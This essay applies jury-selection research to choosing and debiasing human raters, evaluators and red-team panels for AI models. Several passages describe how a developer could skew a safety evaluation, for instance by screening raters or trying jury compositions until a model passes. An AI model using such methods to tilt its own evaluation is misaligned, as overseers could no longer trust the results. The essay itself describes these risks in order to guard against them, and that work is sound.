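Ford (2010), in *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts*, finds almost no evidence for the traditional defence of peremptory strikes, which is that each side removes the people most hostile to it and leaves a fair-minded middle. That defence holds only if lawyers can identify the extreme jurors, they have about as many strikes as there are extreme jurors, and the people in the middle are impartial. In Ford's models, strikes favour people near the middle of the local pool, which makes each jury less diverse in its opinions and can make verdicts less reliable than those of randomly chosen juries.

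The middle of a pool can be biased too. In Little's home county, 63% of those surveyed agreed both that Black women had lower morals than white women and that Black people were more violent than white people. If each side had struck equal numbers of people from opposite ends of that pool, the people left in the middle would still have held those views. A panel of radiologists who all feared for their jobs would have the same problem, because removing the most and least fearful would not make the others neutral.

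Strikes also favour the more skilful side. *Power to Bias?* (Lehmann and Smith, 2013) models jury selection as a series of candidates whom either lawyer can try to remove. In a simplified version, half the candidates lean each way, and each lawyer can recognise those who lean towards the other side. If the defence removes 60% of the prosecution-leaning candidates and the prosecution removes 40% of the defence-leaning ones, then 40% of the first group and 60% of the second remain, and the jury will be 60% defence-leaning on average. If both lawyers were equally skilled, it would be evenly split on average.

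Their data from real trials are consistent with this. When judges gave lawyers more freedom in questioning, the seated jurors favoured the defence more, but almost only in trials where the defence lawyer was the more skilful. Yet the racial make-up of these juries changed by no more than about one juror in twelve. A lawyer can therefore seat a biased jury whose racial make-up is close to that of the pool it came from.

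In other courtrooms, lawyers do strike people by race. The US Supreme Court banned this in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), but if the opposing lawyer objects, the lawyer only has to give a reason unrelated to race, which is easy to invent. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues) reports that in 2019 prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, struck Black people 40% more often than their share of the pool would predict. Defence lawyers struck them 57% less often than that share would predict, and disproportionately struck white people. Arizona's appeal courts had found a *Batson* violation in only 4.4% of the cases they considered.

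### What happened when Arizona abolished strikes

England and Wales abolished peremptory strikes in 1988, and Canada did so in 2019. Arizona became the first US state to abolish them, for trials in which jury selection began after 1 January 2022. Lawyers there can still challenge jurors for cause.

Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, used the change to test whether strikes had affected verdicts. They collected court records from Maricopa County and from New Mexico, a neighbouring state that kept strikes. For each place and period, they calculated the gap between the conviction rates of Hispanic and other defendants tried by juries, comparing people who faced the same charge in the same year. They then calculated

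effect = change in Arizona's gap − change in New Mexico's gap.

Subtracting New Mexico's change removes the influence of anything that affected Hispanic defendants similarly in both places, such as a shift in public attitudes across the Southwest. Their main estimates imply these gaps, in percentage points. A positive number means juries convicted Hispanic defendants more often than others.

| | 2018–2021 | 2022–2024 | Change |
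|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa County, Arizona | +7.5 | −5.6 | −13.1 |
| New Mexico | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 13.3 points. The estimate is 17.3 points if the analysis includes only charges that prosecutors brought at least ten times in a year, and 13.8 if it uses Arizona alone and adjusts for the defendant's age and criminal record, the judge and other details. The margin of error on the main estimate runs from about 3.5 to 23 points, so the effect could be small or very large.

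Another check supports the idea that juries had changed. Before 2022, the courtrooms with the largest gaps in one period tended to have the largest gaps in the next. After the reform, this pattern disappeared, and the gap fell most in the courtrooms where it had been widest. One would expect this if some prosecutors had been striking jurors who might sympathise with Hispanic defendants.

### What else could explain the result?

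Halper and Kashner did not know defendants' ethnicity, so they counted a defendant as Hispanic if most people with the same surname are Hispanic. About 93% of defendants had a surname that indicated fairly clearly whether they were Hispanic. Random mistakes would tend to hide a gap rather than create one.

The mix of cases that reach juries is a more serious worry because juries decide only 1.25% of the county's criminal charges. If Hispanic defendants expected fairer juries after the reform, some with weaker defences might have gone to trial instead of pleading guilty. That would have raised their conviction rate and hidden part of the effect. Halper and Kashner found no significant change in how often defendants went to trial or pleaded guilty, but the strength of the cases could still have changed in ways that court records do not show.

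They also looked at trials that a judge decides without a jury, where abolishing strikes should make no difference, and report that the gap did not change. This check is weak because there were so few of these trials that the margin of error runs from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 51.

The hardest problem is that Arizona changed other rules when it ended peremptory strikes. The new rules encouraged judges to use questionnaires about the specific case and allow broad questioning by lawyers. They also discouraged judges from coaxing people to say they could put their opinions aside. By April 2022, 85% of the county's judges were using such questionnaires, according to McMurdie and colleagues, and 91% later said they had reduced or stopped their attempts to talk jurors out of an admitted bias. Better questions may have removed biased jurors whom the old system missed. Gordon (2024) likewise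 notes in *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona* that the accompanying reforms were meant to serve some of the same purposes as strikes. Comparing Arizona with New Mexico cannot separate the effect of these reforms from the effect of ending strikes, because New Mexico kept its strikes and did not adopt the reforms. The 13 points are therefore best read as an estimate of the combined effect of all Arizona's changes.

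It is also unclear how much fairer the new verdicts are. The gap in conviction rates reversed, from about 8 points against Hispanic defendants to about 6 in their favour. Equal conviction rates would be the right target only if the evidence against both groups were equally strong, and nobody measured that. The old gap might have reflected bias, stronger cases against Hispanic defendants, or both. Still, the result suggests that how courts choose jurors can affect verdicts enough to matter a great deal to a defendant.

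### Who sat on the new juries?

Halper and Kashner had no information about the jurors, but McMurdie and colleagues did, and compared Maricopa County's juries in 2019 with those in 2022. McMurdie, an appeal court judge, had helped write the petition that led the state to abolish strikes, so he had a stake in its success. But the figures come from court records, which others can check.

In criminal trials, the number of jurors who identified as people of colour rose by 6% and the number who identified as Hispanic rose by 15%. Civil trials had 15% more jurors of colour but 4% fewer Hispanic jurors. These changes are small. Hispanic people made up less than 20% of jurors in 2019, so a 15% increase adds at most three percentage points, or about a third of a juror on a jury of twelve.

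So few additional Hispanic jurors seem unlikely to have caused a 13-point change in verdicts by themselves. Prosecutors may also have been striking people of every ethnicity who seemed sympathetic to defendants, such as those who distrusted the police. The new questionnaires may have contributed, or the true effect may be nearer the bottom of its margin of error. Without records of what individual jurors believed, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

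Critics had warned that without strikes, biased people who claimed to be fair would end up on juries and prevent verdicts. Hung juries did not become noticeably more common. Juries failed to agree in 27 of 409 criminal trials in 2019 and in 13 of 195 in 2022, just under 7% in both years. But jurors who share a prejudice will tend to agree, so a steady rate of hung juries is weak evidence that biased people stayed off them.

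Jury selection took only slightly longer after the reform, averaging 0.78 days in 2022 compared with 0.72 before, and courts needed 3.1 prospective jurors for each one seated, down from 4.3. McMurdie and colleagues had no comparison state, and they acknowledge that the pandemic and a rise in jurors' pay in September 2022 could have affected who served.

Opinions of the reform differ according to who gained or lost control over jury selection. *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona* (Fradella, Spohn and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 195 people who work in the state's courts. Judges supported the ban, largely because they thought it had made selection more efficient, while trial lawyers complained that they had less control over the jury and that trials had become less fair. The lawyers may be right about particular cases, but they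 also lost a tool that helped them win. Gordon called the reform workable after interviewing public defenders, who might have been expected to miss the challenges most.

### A rule-following test that changes the panel

Some screens remove people for a good reason but also change the mix of opinions among those who remain. Death qualification is the best-known example. When US prosecutors seek a death sentence, the judge removes prospective jurors whose opposition to the death penalty would prevent them from following the law on sentencing. Opponents who could still impose it may serve.

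Excluding jurors who could never vote for death makes sense for sentencing, because they have settled that question before hearing any evidence. But the same jury normally decides guilt first, and people who oppose the death penalty may also differ from others in how far they trust the police or the prosecution. Suppose that 30 of 100 prospective jurors could never impose a death sentence, and that half of them would vote to convict on some doubtful evidence, compared with 70% of the others. Excluding those 30 raises the share who would convict from 64% to 70%, even though nobody has lied about their views or ignored the evidence.

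Death qualification can also change a jury's racial make-up. In the Little case, 37 of the first 38 Black people interviewed said they opposed the death penalty in principle. Not all of them had to leave, but McConahay and colleagues describe questions about the death penalty as the prosecution's favourite way to get people removed for cause. In the four courts that Lehmann and Smith studied, Black jurors trusted the police less than other jurors and tended to rate the prosecution's case as weaker, so removing more of them would probably have helped the prosecution on the question of guilt. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed death qualification even assuming that it makes juries somewhat more likely to convict.

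An AI developer could make the same mistake with a screening question that seems reasonable. Suppose its guidelines say that hospitals may let software clear some X-rays without a doctor's check, and the developer removes radiologists who say they could never apply that rule. The remaining radiologists can judge whether answers follow the guidelines. But if they also judge how often the software misses tumours, the developer has removed the people most inclined to doubt it. The developer could avoid this by using separate panels and screening only the one that applies the guidelines, much as a court could let one jury decide guilt and another decide the sentence.

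### When only one side chooses

A trial lawyer who wants a favourable jury faces an opponent who wants the opposite, but a developer that chooses its own raters has no such opponent. Suppose that half of the applicants for a safety evaluation lean towards passing the developer's model, half lean towards failing it, and the developer's selection process removes 60% of the second group. Of every 100 applicants, 50 favourable and 20 unfavourable ones remain, so 71% of the panel leans towards a pass.

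A developer could do this unintentionally by using an entrance test that rewards agreement with its staff, if the staff think well of their own model. An outsider who checked the panel's age, sex and ethnicity might notice nothing, because the panel could look much like the pool it came from, as the juries in *Power to Bias?* did. Requiring a reason for each removal would probably not help much either, because the developer could write "inconsistent ratings" as easily as lawyers give neutral explanations under the *Batson* rule.

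In much of its work, though, a developer has different incentives from a trial lawyer. The lawyer benefits from any verdict for the client, right or wrong, whereas a developer that trains a medical assistant on flattering ratings ends up with a worse assistant. The developer therefore has good reason to want accurate judgments in training and when looking for faults to fix. Its position is closer to the lawyer's when it will use the ratings to persuade others, as in a published comparison with a competitor or a safety test that regulators will read.

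A developer can also use raters' past work to decide whom to keep. This helps identify careless raters, but the developer could also drop people because of their verdicts, which would be like dismissing a juror after hearing her vote.

Arizona's solution would not transfer easily to raters. When the state abolished strikes, its courts still summoned people roughly at random, and judges still removed those who could not be fair. Raters apply for the job, and a developer has to turn away those who lack the necessary knowledge. If the developer stopped removing raters without explanation but changed nothing else, its panel would still be as one-sided as its pool of qualified applicants.

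## How can raters' bias be measured and reduced without excluding people?

A developer that keeps raters who have a stake in the outcome needs to know how much that stake biases their ratings. Each rater judges hundreds of items, so the developer can vary one feature across the items and see whether the rater's choices change with it.

### A test with swapped labels

The reward model's formula treats every choice as a judgment of quality. An extra term allows for a rater who also favours some other feature of the answers:

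P(rater j prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + β_j(x_A − x_B)).

Here x is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and β_j is how strongly rater j favors the feature. A rater's general harshness still cancels, but a preference for a feature cancels only when both answers have it or neither does. Suppose the feature is a label naming a human author, and a rater's β is 0.85. When the AI-labeled answer is one point better than the human-labeled one, an unbiased rater picks the worse answer 27% of the time, but this rater picks it 46% of the time.

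To estimate β, a developer could collect 40 pairs of answers that earlier raters, working without labels, had judged about equally good. In each pair, a coin flip decides which answer gets a human label and which gets an AI label. Any small difference in quality is then as likely to help one label as the other. If a rater picks the human label 28 times,

β ≈ ln(28 / 12) ≈ 0.85, with a standard error of √(1/28 + 1/12) ≈ 0.35.

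The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the estimate. The true β could plausibly be between 0.17 and 1.52, which means she would choose the human label between 54% and 82% of the time in the long run. She is probably biased, but 40 pairs are too few to measure the bias precisely. About eight in every 1,000 unbiased raters would also choose the human label 28 or more times by chance, so a developer that tests a large workforce should retest people before acting on a result.

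Weaker biases take far more work to find. A rater who would choose the human label 55% of the time has a β of 0.20, and she has to judge about 400 pairs before the standard error falls to 0.10. Even then, the test would detect her bias only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 800 pairs. At five minutes a pair, 400 pairs take 33 hours, which would cost about $13,000 for an attorney paid $400 an hour. Testing a group for a shared bias is much cheaper, because ten raters can supply 400 pairs by judging 40 each.

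Raters may also recognise the test. If labels appear only on a few unusual pairs, a rater can guess their purpose and avoid showing bias until the labels stop appearing. A developer can make this less likely by spreading the pairs over several weeks and showing labels on some ordinary items too. Because half the labels are false, the developer should tell raters in advance that it sometimes alters them. Some raters may then ignore all labels, which spoils the measurement but doesn't harm their work.

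### When the stake lies in the answer itself

A radiologist who fears for her job may be biased about what an answer recommends. A developer cannot isolate that bias by changing the recommendation at random, because the change may also make the answer better or worse. If she prefers an answer with "a radiologist must check every scan" added, her preference could reflect knowledge rather than bias.

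Developers already mix questions with known answers, called "golden questions", into raters' work to catch people who aren't trying. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), for example, models effort as a number from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (fully committed). The same questions can measure bias if the developer sorts them by whose interests the right answer serves. Suppose a radiologist answers 50 questions where the evidence favours the software and 50 where it favours a human check. If she gets 15 wrong in the first set and 5 in the second, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. If the two sets are equally difficult and the answer key is right, poor knowledge would tend to raise both error rates.

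A single test of a rater's bias may also go out of date. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material could lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. In one illustration, 20% of judgments come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, which gives the comforting answer a lead of only 0.12 points in the reward model. But further training multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

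This is a hypothesis with invented numbers. Nobody has shown that it happens in preference data, but it is easy to check. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose comparing raters' choices with the time they have spent on the task and the share of distressing items they have recently seen. A developer could also check by repeating the golden questions at intervals.

### Blinding, recusal and disclosure

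The simplest remedy is to hide whatever triggers the bias. Removing authors' names prevents the label effects found in experiments, and hiding the developer's identity keeps raters from favouring whoever pays them, as the forensic experts in Murrie's study tended to do. The developer should also give all answers the same formatting and remove sentences in which a model names itself.

Blinding fails when raters recognise the source, as professional writers may with AI prose. A developer can check for this by asking raters to guess who wrote each answer after they have scored it. If they are right much more often than chance, the blinding isn't working. Blinding also doesn't reduce bias that comes from a rater's stake in the subject itself.

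A rater who has a stake in some items can be recused from those and still rate the rest. If 50 of a radiologist's 1,000 comparisons concern software that could replace her, the developer can give those 50 to someone else and keep 95% of her work. The developer should use raters' declared interests to decide which items to assign them, and should also let raters withdraw from an item when they notice a conflict. Either way, it should pay them for the items they miss, so that they don't lose money by being honest.

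The argument for recusal is based on arithmetic rather than trials with raters. It is weaker when everyone who understands an item has the same stake. Sorting by topic will also miss some items. For example, a question about hospital budgets may not mention radiology, yet the better answer may be to employ fewer radiologists.

Disclosing raters' conflicts of interest does not by itself change the ratings, but recusal depends on it. Readers of a published evaluation need less detail than the developer does. It would help them to know, for example, that four of nine graders had worked for the developer and none for its competitors, which the developer can disclose without naming anyone. Readers still could not tell how much to discount the result, so the developer should also publish the scores with and without those four graders.

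### Panels with opposed stakes

When a panel includes people with opposed stakes, their biases partly cancel in the average score. Discussion between them might also improve their judgments. In the best-known study of this, *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) showed mock juries the trial of a Black defendant. Most participants were on jury duty at a Michigan courthouse. Some juries had six white members, and others had four white and two Black members. He avoided juries with a single Black member because a lone dissenter tends to stay quiet or give in.

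The mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information, partly because their white jurors mentioned more facts from the case than white jurors on all-white juries did. White jurors on mixed juries also made fewer errors. They were more lenient towards the defendant even before discussion began, so the make-up of the group affected them without any new arguments. Diamond and Hans describe a later experiment on a murder case in which all-white juries discussed fewer facts when the defendant and victim were Black than when they were white. Mixed juries showed no significant difference.

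Better discussion did not clearly change the verdicts. *Racially Mixed Juries Deliberate More*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, reports that of 29 juries, 16 acquitted, 12 reached no unanimous decision and one, an all-white jury, convicted. One conviction is too few to show whether mixed juries reach different results.

*Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, by Christopher Karpowitz and colleagues in The Journal of Politics, describes a much larger experiment that also found that minority members influenced others' opinions more than the group's decisions. Several thousand Americans, randomly assigned to juries of six, decided how severely to punish a company whose conduct had led to an injury. People of colour generally wanted harsher punishments. After the first discussion, jurors of every background who had sat with more people of colour privately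 preferred harsher punishments too, but their juries' unanimous verdicts were no harsher. Jurors whose views were far from those of the rest of their group had trouble moving the verdict, and this disadvantage was about 50% larger for jurors of colour than for white jurors.

These experiments varied race, not financial or professional stakes, so they are only indirect evidence about raters. They still suggest how to run a mixed panel. Each side should have at least two members. Raters should discuss an item and then score it privately, and the developer should average those scores instead of asking for an agreed verdict, because minority influence disappeared in agreed verdicts. Most raters now work alone and would get none of the benefits of discussion. Panels that discuss items cost more, so they are better suited to evaluations than to large preference datasets.

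In Sommers's study, half of the juries answered questions about racism before the trial, and this made jurors more lenient. Asking raters about their attitudes to AI just before they start work could similarly change how they rate.

### Correcting for each rater's bias

A developer can also leave the panel as it is and correct the ratings. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds the bias term from the formula above to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training without a reward model. The developer names a feature, and training estimates each rater's β for that feature while adjusting the model. A choice then counts for less if it agrees with the rater's bias, because bias explains part of it, and for more if it goes against that bias. The correction has no effect when both answers have the feature or neither does.

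Their first test used 60 simulated raters with known biases. The researchers added signatures to chatbot answers, using first names that Americans associate with women or men and with Black or white people. If two answers were otherwise equal, a typical simulated rater would choose the one with a favoured kind of name 73% of the time. Ordinary training amplified this bias, raising the model's use of women's names from about half the time to more than 96%. The correction removed between 81% and 95% of such shifts, depending on the model and the kind of name, and another AI model found no loss of quality. The correction removed the least when a third of the raters leaned the other way, because their votes partly hid the bias of the rest.

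The test was easy because the simulated raters followed the formula that the method assumes. The researchers then used choices by 227 real raters, who tended to prefer longer answers. Ordinary training lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), and the correction brought them back to about 340. A longer answer is sometimes better, so it is hard to say whether the correction was large enough. A method designed specifically to counter length bias removed more of the increase but left the model biased toward shorter answers.

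The main limit, which Ferrara and colleagues prove mathematically, is that votes can show how raters' biases differ but not how biased the raters are as a group. Suppose that, between answers equal in every other way, a radiologist chooses the one that requires a human check 73% of the time and an engineer does so 50% of the time. One explanation is that the check adds nothing to the answer's quality, the radiologist has a bias (β) of 1, and the engineer is unbiased. Another is that the check makes an answer one point better, the radiologist is unbiased, and the engineer has a β of −1. Both explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes would not show which is correct.

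The votes alone cannot settle the question. By default, the method keeps the feature as common as it was before this stage of training, which also preserves any bias the model already had. A developer can set a different target, such as equal use of men's and women's names, but someone has to decide what that target should be. Ferrara and colleagues also suggest using a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased, who may be hard to find. A swapped-label test solves the problem for labels, because a randomly assigned label cannot make an answer better. Golden questions can solve it for raters who have a stake in the subject.

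An earlier model by some of the same researchers suggests that individual raters' biases can be estimated accurately. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that in tests on simulated evaluators with biases from −5 to 5, the model's typical error was at most about 0.55. When applied to real comparisons of faces, the model identified people who often misjudged men's ages more than women's, or the reverse.

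Correction works only for features that the developer thinks to name and can detect in an answer. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of two planted biases, the other stayed in the model. Detecting a woman's name with a formula is far easier than detecting flattery of radiologists. Estimates of raters' bias are also sensitive information, and the researchers recommend treating them as personal data. A rater could lose work because she is recorded as biased against AI, based on an estimate with a large margin of error.

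### Letting the developer choose whose judgment counts

Some disagreements between raters do not come from bias that a developer should remove. If people disagree about whether a comment is offensive, someone has to decide whose view counts, and a majority vote settles this without anyone noticing. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has the user make that choice explicitly. It trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The user then describes who should fill twelve jury seats, for example six women and six men. The program draws matching raters and combines their predicted judgments, then repeats this with other draws to measure how much the result depends on who was picked.

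On a five-point toxicity scale (0 to 4), the predictions differed from individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer for all raters. A version that used only the raters' demographic groups had an average error of 0.81, so much of the improvement came from modeling each rater individually. The standard model was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, which the new method reduced to 0.65.

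Gordon and colleagues also asked people who moderate online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters, and using them changed the verdict on 14% of comments. We can't say that the new verdicts were more correct, but the change shows that a developer can substantially affect verdicts just by accepting whatever mix of raters it recruited.

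The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic when its average score is above 1. If eight jurors come from a group predicted to score it 1.4 and four from a group predicted to score it 0.4, the average is 1.07 and the comment is toxic. Moving one seat to the second group lowers the average to 0.98, and the comment passes. A verdict that depends on one seat deserves review by real people.

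Juries could also vary with the subject. Gordon and colleagues suggest keeping six permanent seats and filling the other six according to each comment's topic. A developer that had recorded raters' interests could use the same method to recuse raters after collecting their ratings, by leaving shareholders out of the jury for questions about their own company.

Because the developer chooses the jury, one that wants its model to pass a safety test could easily try several compositions and report the most favourable result. It should therefore fix the composition before it sees the results, and publish it. The jurors' votes are also only predictions, and an average error of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4 is large enough to misrepresent someone. The people whose votes are predicted never saw the comment and cannot object.

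### Finding answers that opposed camps both rate highly

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method, which predicts each rating as

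rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

The first term is the average tendency to call notes helpful, and the second is rater u's leniency. The product f_u × f_n is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The program estimates these leanings from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for leniency and leaning, and a note appears publicly only if i_n reaches 0.40.

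Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. The first note is rated helpful by 95% of the left and 5% of the right, or 86% of all raters. The second is rated helpful by 80% of each side. The system's earlier rule required 84% approval, so it would show only the first note. If each side counts equally, the first note scores 50% and the second 80%, so the second ranks higher even though fewer people found it helpful.

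Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method on users who did not write or rate notes. People who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post it corrected. In an earlier comparison, notes selected by the new method reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes selected by the old rule. In an experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts.

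A developer could treat radiologists and software shareholders as opposed camps in the same way, and train on answers that both rate well. But this could go wrong if raters also disagree about something else, as later research on X suggests. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters disagree along at least two lines. One is left against right, and the researchers interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful, but a system that models only one line of disagreement cannot distinguish an unhelpful note from one that splits people along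 the other. Raters of medical AI might likewise divide over trust in machines as well as over their jobs.

Bad-faith raters are a further risk. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran the published program on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, no helpful note appeared. The program tries to remove raters who often disagree with the final result, but at that share the bad-faith raters had shifted the result itself. Even with honest raters, the program withheld more than 40% of helpful notes under every realistic condition tested, compared with 1.3% when every rater judged every note. This is encouraging for AI developers because they can assign raters to the same items, whereas X has to wait for volunteers.

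Removing people for disagreeing also changes how the others behave. In September 2022, the platform began scoring users on whether their ratings matched the final verdict on notes, and required a minimum score before they could write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 1,202 users who rated notes both before and after the change. The correlation between their ratings and their estimated political match with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Across all raters, the share who leaned with the minority fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. The researchers conclude that people in the minority began to vote as they expected the majority to. Elon Musk's purchase of the company that October may also have affected how people rated, but users who joined before the change shifted more than those who joined after it.

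Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by their stability rather than their agreement with the majority. Their program subtracts each person's leniency and leaning, then gives more weight to people whose remaining errors are small. Someone whose remaining errors are half as large as another's gets four times the weight, even if she usually disagrees with the majority. This method predicted new ratings better than the platform's did. It does not show who is right, since a stable rater can be consistently wrong. Stability is still a better basis for a developer's audits than agreement, because it gives honest dissenters no reason to hide their views.

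### Is agreement between camps evidence of truth?

Two camps sometimes agree on something false, or disagree because one of them is right, so this method cannot use agreement to define the truth. Agreement can still be evidence, and its strength depends on what each camp wanted to believe.

Suppose an answer says that hospitals can safely let software clear certain scans. A radiologist who fears for her job approves 60% of such answers when they are accurate and 10% when they are not, a ratio of 6. A shareholder in the software company approves 95% of the accurate ones and 70% of the inaccurate ones, a ratio of about 1.4. If the answer had a 50% chance of being accurate before anyone rated it, and the raters judge independently, approval from both raises that chance to 89%. Approval from two such shareholders raises it only to 65%. The radiologist's approval is stronger evidence because she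 had a reason to reject the answer.

The calculation fails if both people rely on the same flawed study, because their approvals are then no longer independent. By the same calculation, requiring both approvals would let through only 7% of inaccurate answers but would also reject 43% of accurate ones. Rejecting that many accurate answers may be acceptable when a bad answer does much more harm than a missing one, which is how Wojcik and colleagues justified their strict threshold. But requiring agreement is a poor way to decide what a model should learn about medicine, because facts that one profession dislikes would gradually disappear from the training data.

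Their survey doesn't resolve the objection either. It found that notes made people less likely to believe posts that contributors had called misleading, but a persuasive, mistaken note could have had the same effect. A developer should therefore use agreement between camps mainly for questions of tone and fairness. When camps split on a factual question, that is a reason to have someone check the evidence and to base the answer on what they find.

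### Drawing raters at random

All these methods let the developer control who joins the pool, which random selection would prevent. Diamond and Hans argue that courts should draw jurors at random from a cross-section of the community, partly because such juries bring more views to the evidence and partly because the public is more likely to accept their verdicts. Random selection also suits raters in the role that Coyne compares to a mini-legislature, where they decide contested questions for everyone else.

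A random draw represents the public only on average. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a panel of twelve has a 28% chance of including none of its members and a 34% chance of including at least the two Sommers thought necessary. A developer can fix this by using larger panels or by drawing separately from each group. Refusals are harder to deal with. Courts struggle with incomplete lists and unanswered letters even though they can summon people, while a developer can only invite them. Those who accept may be unusually interested in AI or short of money.

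Some questions, such as how often software misses a tumour, still need experts, but a developer can choose those experts at random too. It could publish a knowledge test, let anyone who passes join a pool, and have an outside body randomly draw the panel from that pool. The panel would still share any bias common in the profession, but the developer could no longer favour experts who think well of its model unless it wrote the test to do so.

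## How should a red-team panel be chosen?

A developer should choose red-teamers for the range of failures they can find together, even if that means passing over some of the strongest applicants. The developer keeps a list of every failure the panel finds, so one that only a single member could have found still counts, whereas averaging graders' scores can hide one person's insight among other people's mistakes.

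### Counting what a panel finds

The number of different failures that two people find is

total = first person's finds + second person's finds − finds in common.

Suppose two leading experts each find 40 failures in a medical chatbot, but they think so much alike that they find the same 40. Two weaker testers find 30 each, with 5 in common, so together they find 55. An entrance test that scored each applicant separately would pick the two experts, even though the weaker pair finds 15 more failures.

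A developer could instead give applicants a day with an older model, compare what they find, and keep adding whoever contributes the most new failures. This doesn't always produce the best panel. If one of the experts shares 20 finds with each of the weaker testers, the developer would pick her first and a weaker tester second, and the pair would have 50 finds instead of 55. But mathematicians have proved that a panel chosen this way always finds at least 63% as many of the failures in the trial as the best possible panel of the same size. The developer should also give dangerous failures more weight, since one serious failure may matter more than 55 trivial ones.

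Unusual knowledge is more useful in a search than in a vote. If ten people each have a 5% chance of finding a particular failure, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one specialist has a 50% chance and the other nine have none, the average is still 5%, but the panel's chance rises to 50%. In a vote on whether the same failure was serious, the other nine could outvote the specialist.

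The overlap between two people's finds also gives a rough estimate of how many failures exist. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The estimate is

failures in total ≈ first person's finds × second person's finds / finds in common.

For the weaker testers, the formula gives an estimated total of 30 × 30 / 5 = 180 failures, so about 125 remain undiscovered. For the experts it gives 40, which would mean they had found everything, but the formula is reliable only if people search independently. Two experts who think alike could find the same 40 failures and miss hundreds of others. Testers should therefore work separately at first, and a developer should not treat heavy overlap as proof that the search is complete.

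### When a stake helps

A personal stake in the outcome can make someone a good red-teamer, even if it would make her a poor grader. A radiologist who fears that software will replace her has a reason to keep looking for its mistakes after a neutral tester would have stopped. Some of her reports will be false alarms, but other people can check them.

Suppose she files 60 reports, 30 of them describing real failures, while a neutral tester files 25, 20 of them real. Choosing her gives the developer ten more real failures and 35 more reports to check. If each check takes an hour, each additional failure takes three and a half hours to find. That is worth the time for a missed tumour but not for a clumsy sentence.

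Her stake still affects which failures she looks for. She will probably search for missed tumours, and she has less reason to look for answers that tell patients to wait for a radiologist when waiting is dangerous. A shareholder in the software company has the opposite incentives. If both search, the list may cover both kinds of failure. Their stakes don't have to be equally strong, though they would if their scores were being averaged and the biases had to cancel out.

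A red-teamer with a stake in the model's success is more dangerous than one who is hostile to it, because colleagues can check a false alarm but not a failure that someone chose not to look for or report. If a shareholder reports a failure, her report is credible because it goes against her interest, but if she finds nothing, that is little evidence that the software is sound. A finding of "no serious failures" is a judgment about the whole search, so the developer should not rely on people who gain from a pass to make it.

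Colleagues also can't verify every failure that a red-teamer reports. A report that an answer is "irresponsible", for example, is partly the red-teamer's opinion. Even when a failure clearly exists, its seriousness is usually a matter of judgment.

### Should other people confirm and grade the finds?

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its products, and different people often confirm them. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), outside researchers submit reports to Google, whose reviewers pass the issues on to the responsible product teams. One report can lead to several bugs, and the study counts bugs only after removing duplicates. A red team's total depends on similar counting decisions, because 55 reports might describe 55 failures or one fault that shows up in 55 ways.

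The main argument for separate graders is that red-teamers have a reason to exaggerate their own findings. A red-teamer who earns a bonus for serious failures should not decide which of the failures she found are serious. Even without a bonus, people tend to value what took them a long time to find. Separate graders can also apply one standard to every report without knowing who wrote it.

But graders may not understand the reports they reject. A nurse might report that a chatbot's advice on wound care would lead a frightened patient to stop treatment, and a grader who has never met such a patient could mark the advice as harmless. Graders who work for the developer also have a stake of their own, since they may prefer a shorter list of problems.

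Confirming a failure is hard because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a failure occurs once in 20 attempts on average, a grader who tries five times will miss it 77% of the time, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A saved conversation can prove that the failure happened, and repeated attempts show how often it happens.

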